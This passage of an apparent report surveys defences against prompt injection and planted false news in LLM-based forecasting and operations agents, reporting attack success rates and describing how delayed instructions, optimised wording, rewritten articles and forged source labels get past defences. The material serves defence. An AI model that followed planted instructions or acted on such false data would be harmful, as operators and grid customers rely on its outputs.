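Developers can also train a language model to keep instructions and data apart. StruQ marks the boundary between the operator's instruction and the data with reserved tokens, and trains the model to follow only the instruction. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of answers, one following the operator's instruction and one following the attacker's, so that it learns to favour the first.

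*LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B. On data similar to the training data, ordinary planted instructions succeeded 89 per cent of the time with no defence, 9 per cent with StruQ and 1.4 per cent with Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign was much weaker on unfamiliar tasks, where attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time on questions about scientific papers and 44 per cent on questions that combine several documents.

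They attribute this to Meta-SecAlign's training on attacks whose answers looked nothing like the correct one, such as a number where the operator had asked for "true" or "false". LocalAlign instead trains on wrong answers that resemble the right one, which reduced the two rates to 7 and 8 per cent. The rate for combined documents was still 23 per cent against attacks adapted to the defence.

This matters for forecasting because an attacker may want a forecast very close to the correct one, such as 1,040 megawatts instead of 1,000. Gong and colleagues tested question answering, tool use and similar tasks, so their results don't show how well any of these methods would protect a row of numbers.

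An attacker may also plant an instruction that takes effect only later. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, a 2026 paper on these attacks, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of immediate instructions from 18.7 per cent to zero, but 11.8 per cent of delayed ones still worked. When they took effect, the planted text was already part of the conversation history. Delayed instructions are therefore a risk for a control-room assistant that remembers earlier messages, but not for an overnight forecaster that starts each run with a fresh prompt.

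SecInfer leaves the model unchanged but uses more computing time for each answer. It asks the model the same question five times, each time with a randomly chosen set of background instructions on how to reason. If the answer must come from a fixed list, SecInfer discards any answer not on the list and takes the most common remaining one. Otherwise, it groups similar answers, and a second language model picks the one that best fits the operator's request.

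In most tests by Liu and colleagues, this reduced the success rate of attacks to almost zero, even when the attacker knew about the defence. The defence increased the time per answer from 0.09 to 0.61 seconds on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues also found that attacks with optimised wording beat Meta-SecAlign 25 to 63 per cent of the time. Gong and colleagues report rates of 0 to 2.4 per cent for the same kind of attack, but on different tasks, so neither range is a reliable guide to a new application.

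SecInfer rejects answers that don't fit the operator's request, which makes it especially weak in forecasting. Someone attacking a demand forecaster will usually want a different demand forecast, and a row of 48 wrong values still fits the request. When the attacker's task was of the same type as the operator's (both involved judging whether a review was positive), SecInfer reduced the attack's success rate only from 90 to 79 per cent.

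Injection detectors scan the input for planted instructions and either raise an alarm or remove them. Pasquini and colleagues tested three detectors, and each missed most or all of the false diagnoses used in their attack. Detectors can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. In the SecInfer experiments, a detector combined with a tool that removes suspicious text lowered accuracy on clean news articles from 79 to 73 per cent, partly because the detector flagged some of them.

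### When the text is false but contains no instruction

Training a model to ignore instructions in the text it reads doesn't protect it from a false notice of a steelworks closure, because the notice contains no instructions. The notice would also pass the pipeline's checks if it named a real site and a plausible change in demand. A false reading can also be plausible. If the true value is 1,000 megawatts, nothing about 1,020 shows that it is wrong. The system needs information from another source to reject a false notice or a false reading.

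Checking where the text came from could be a first step. The operator's software must label each item's source when it fetches the item, rather than rely on the item's own text, since anyone can type a news agency's name above an article. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an experiment in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the request that produced it fixed this weakness.

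The label also has to stay attached to the text through later processing. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of systems that merge an agent's stored memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of system and model, a claim lost the limits its source had placed on its use. A forecaster that merges many articles into one daily summary, like the one Ram and colleagues built, could lose track of its sources in the same way. Summarising trusted and untrusted sources separately would help.

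Source labels are most useful when fixed rules act on them. News-reading models weighted false articles roughly equally whoever the supposed publisher was, so showing the label to the model may achieve little. A rule could instead let only notices from the steelworks' authenticated account change the forecast. The rule would fail if someone took over the account, and it would exclude true reports from everyone else.

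Systems that depend on open news can't draw on only a few accounts. For these systems, Zhang and Stadie tested two defences. One asks a language model to remove passages that look fabricated. The other, partitioned retrieval, splits the news archive into parts, makes a separate forecast from each and reports the median. Suppose a utility uses five parts, and a false article in one of them lowers that part's forecast to 860 megawatts while the others give 1,000, 1,005, 1,010 and 1,015. The median is 1,005, so the false article has almost no effect, but neither would a true report that appeared in only one part.

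Partitioned retrieval and the filter each stopped a single false article, but rewritten copies of the article got past partitioned retrieval, and a genuine article with one altered figure got past the filter. Together, the two defences stopped these attacks when there were four articles but not when there were sixteen. The combination also changed 29 per cent of decisions when there was no attack, discarded 39 per cent of the genuine news and needed 48 calls to a language model instead of one. Partitioned retrieval only works if the operator controls the archive, so a system that searches the open web would have to rely on the filter alone.

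Lu and Zhang also found an easy way around each of the basic defences they tested, and they describe checking sources and confirming reports as open problems. Confirmation has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, because one person can publish the same false story in several places and defeat a simple count of reports. For a steelworks closure, the utility could phone a number it already has, or check the site's meter once the closure is due to begin.

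Independent measurements can also expose false readings. On a power grid, consumption must equal generation plus net imports minus losses. If someone raises every demand reading by 20 megawatts, the two sides will differ by 20 megawatts. A utility that knows its losses to within 10 megawatts could notice this, though it would miss changes within that margin. The measurements must be independent. Two weather suppliers that resell the same forecast, for example, would agree even if it was wrong.

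### Limiting what a forecast can trigger

Some false information will probably get through, so an operator should also limit the harm it can cause. Bilal and colleagues recommend specifying which tools an operations agent may use at each level of authority and which checks it can't bypass, such as human approval, a small trial before a full change, and a way to undo the change. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) applies this to a security monitoring system. One component screens the model's inputs and outputs, and another, outside the model, blocks actions that an attacker has induced.

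These validators can also be misled if they rely on the same evidence as the model. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes defence agents whose reports lead to action only after fixed code has checked them. One rule requires every machine named in a report to appear in the telemetry the agent received. This stops the model from inventing a target, but an attacker who can influence the telemetry may be able to put a real machine's name there. *PocketAgents* lists cleaning the evidence among its next priorities.

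Wang and Saxena suggest capping how much a trading agent can change its position in one decision. The cap would reduce the loss when false news changes the decision, and it doesn't require recognising the attack. They don't report measuring its effect.

A utility could let text change its automatic power purchases by up to 50 megawatts and require staff to confirm anything larger. The limit would have to apply to all notices combined, since ten false notices, each changing purchases by 50 megawatts, could otherwise change them by 500. If an 80-megawatt steelworks really closed, the limit would delay the response until someone confirmed it.
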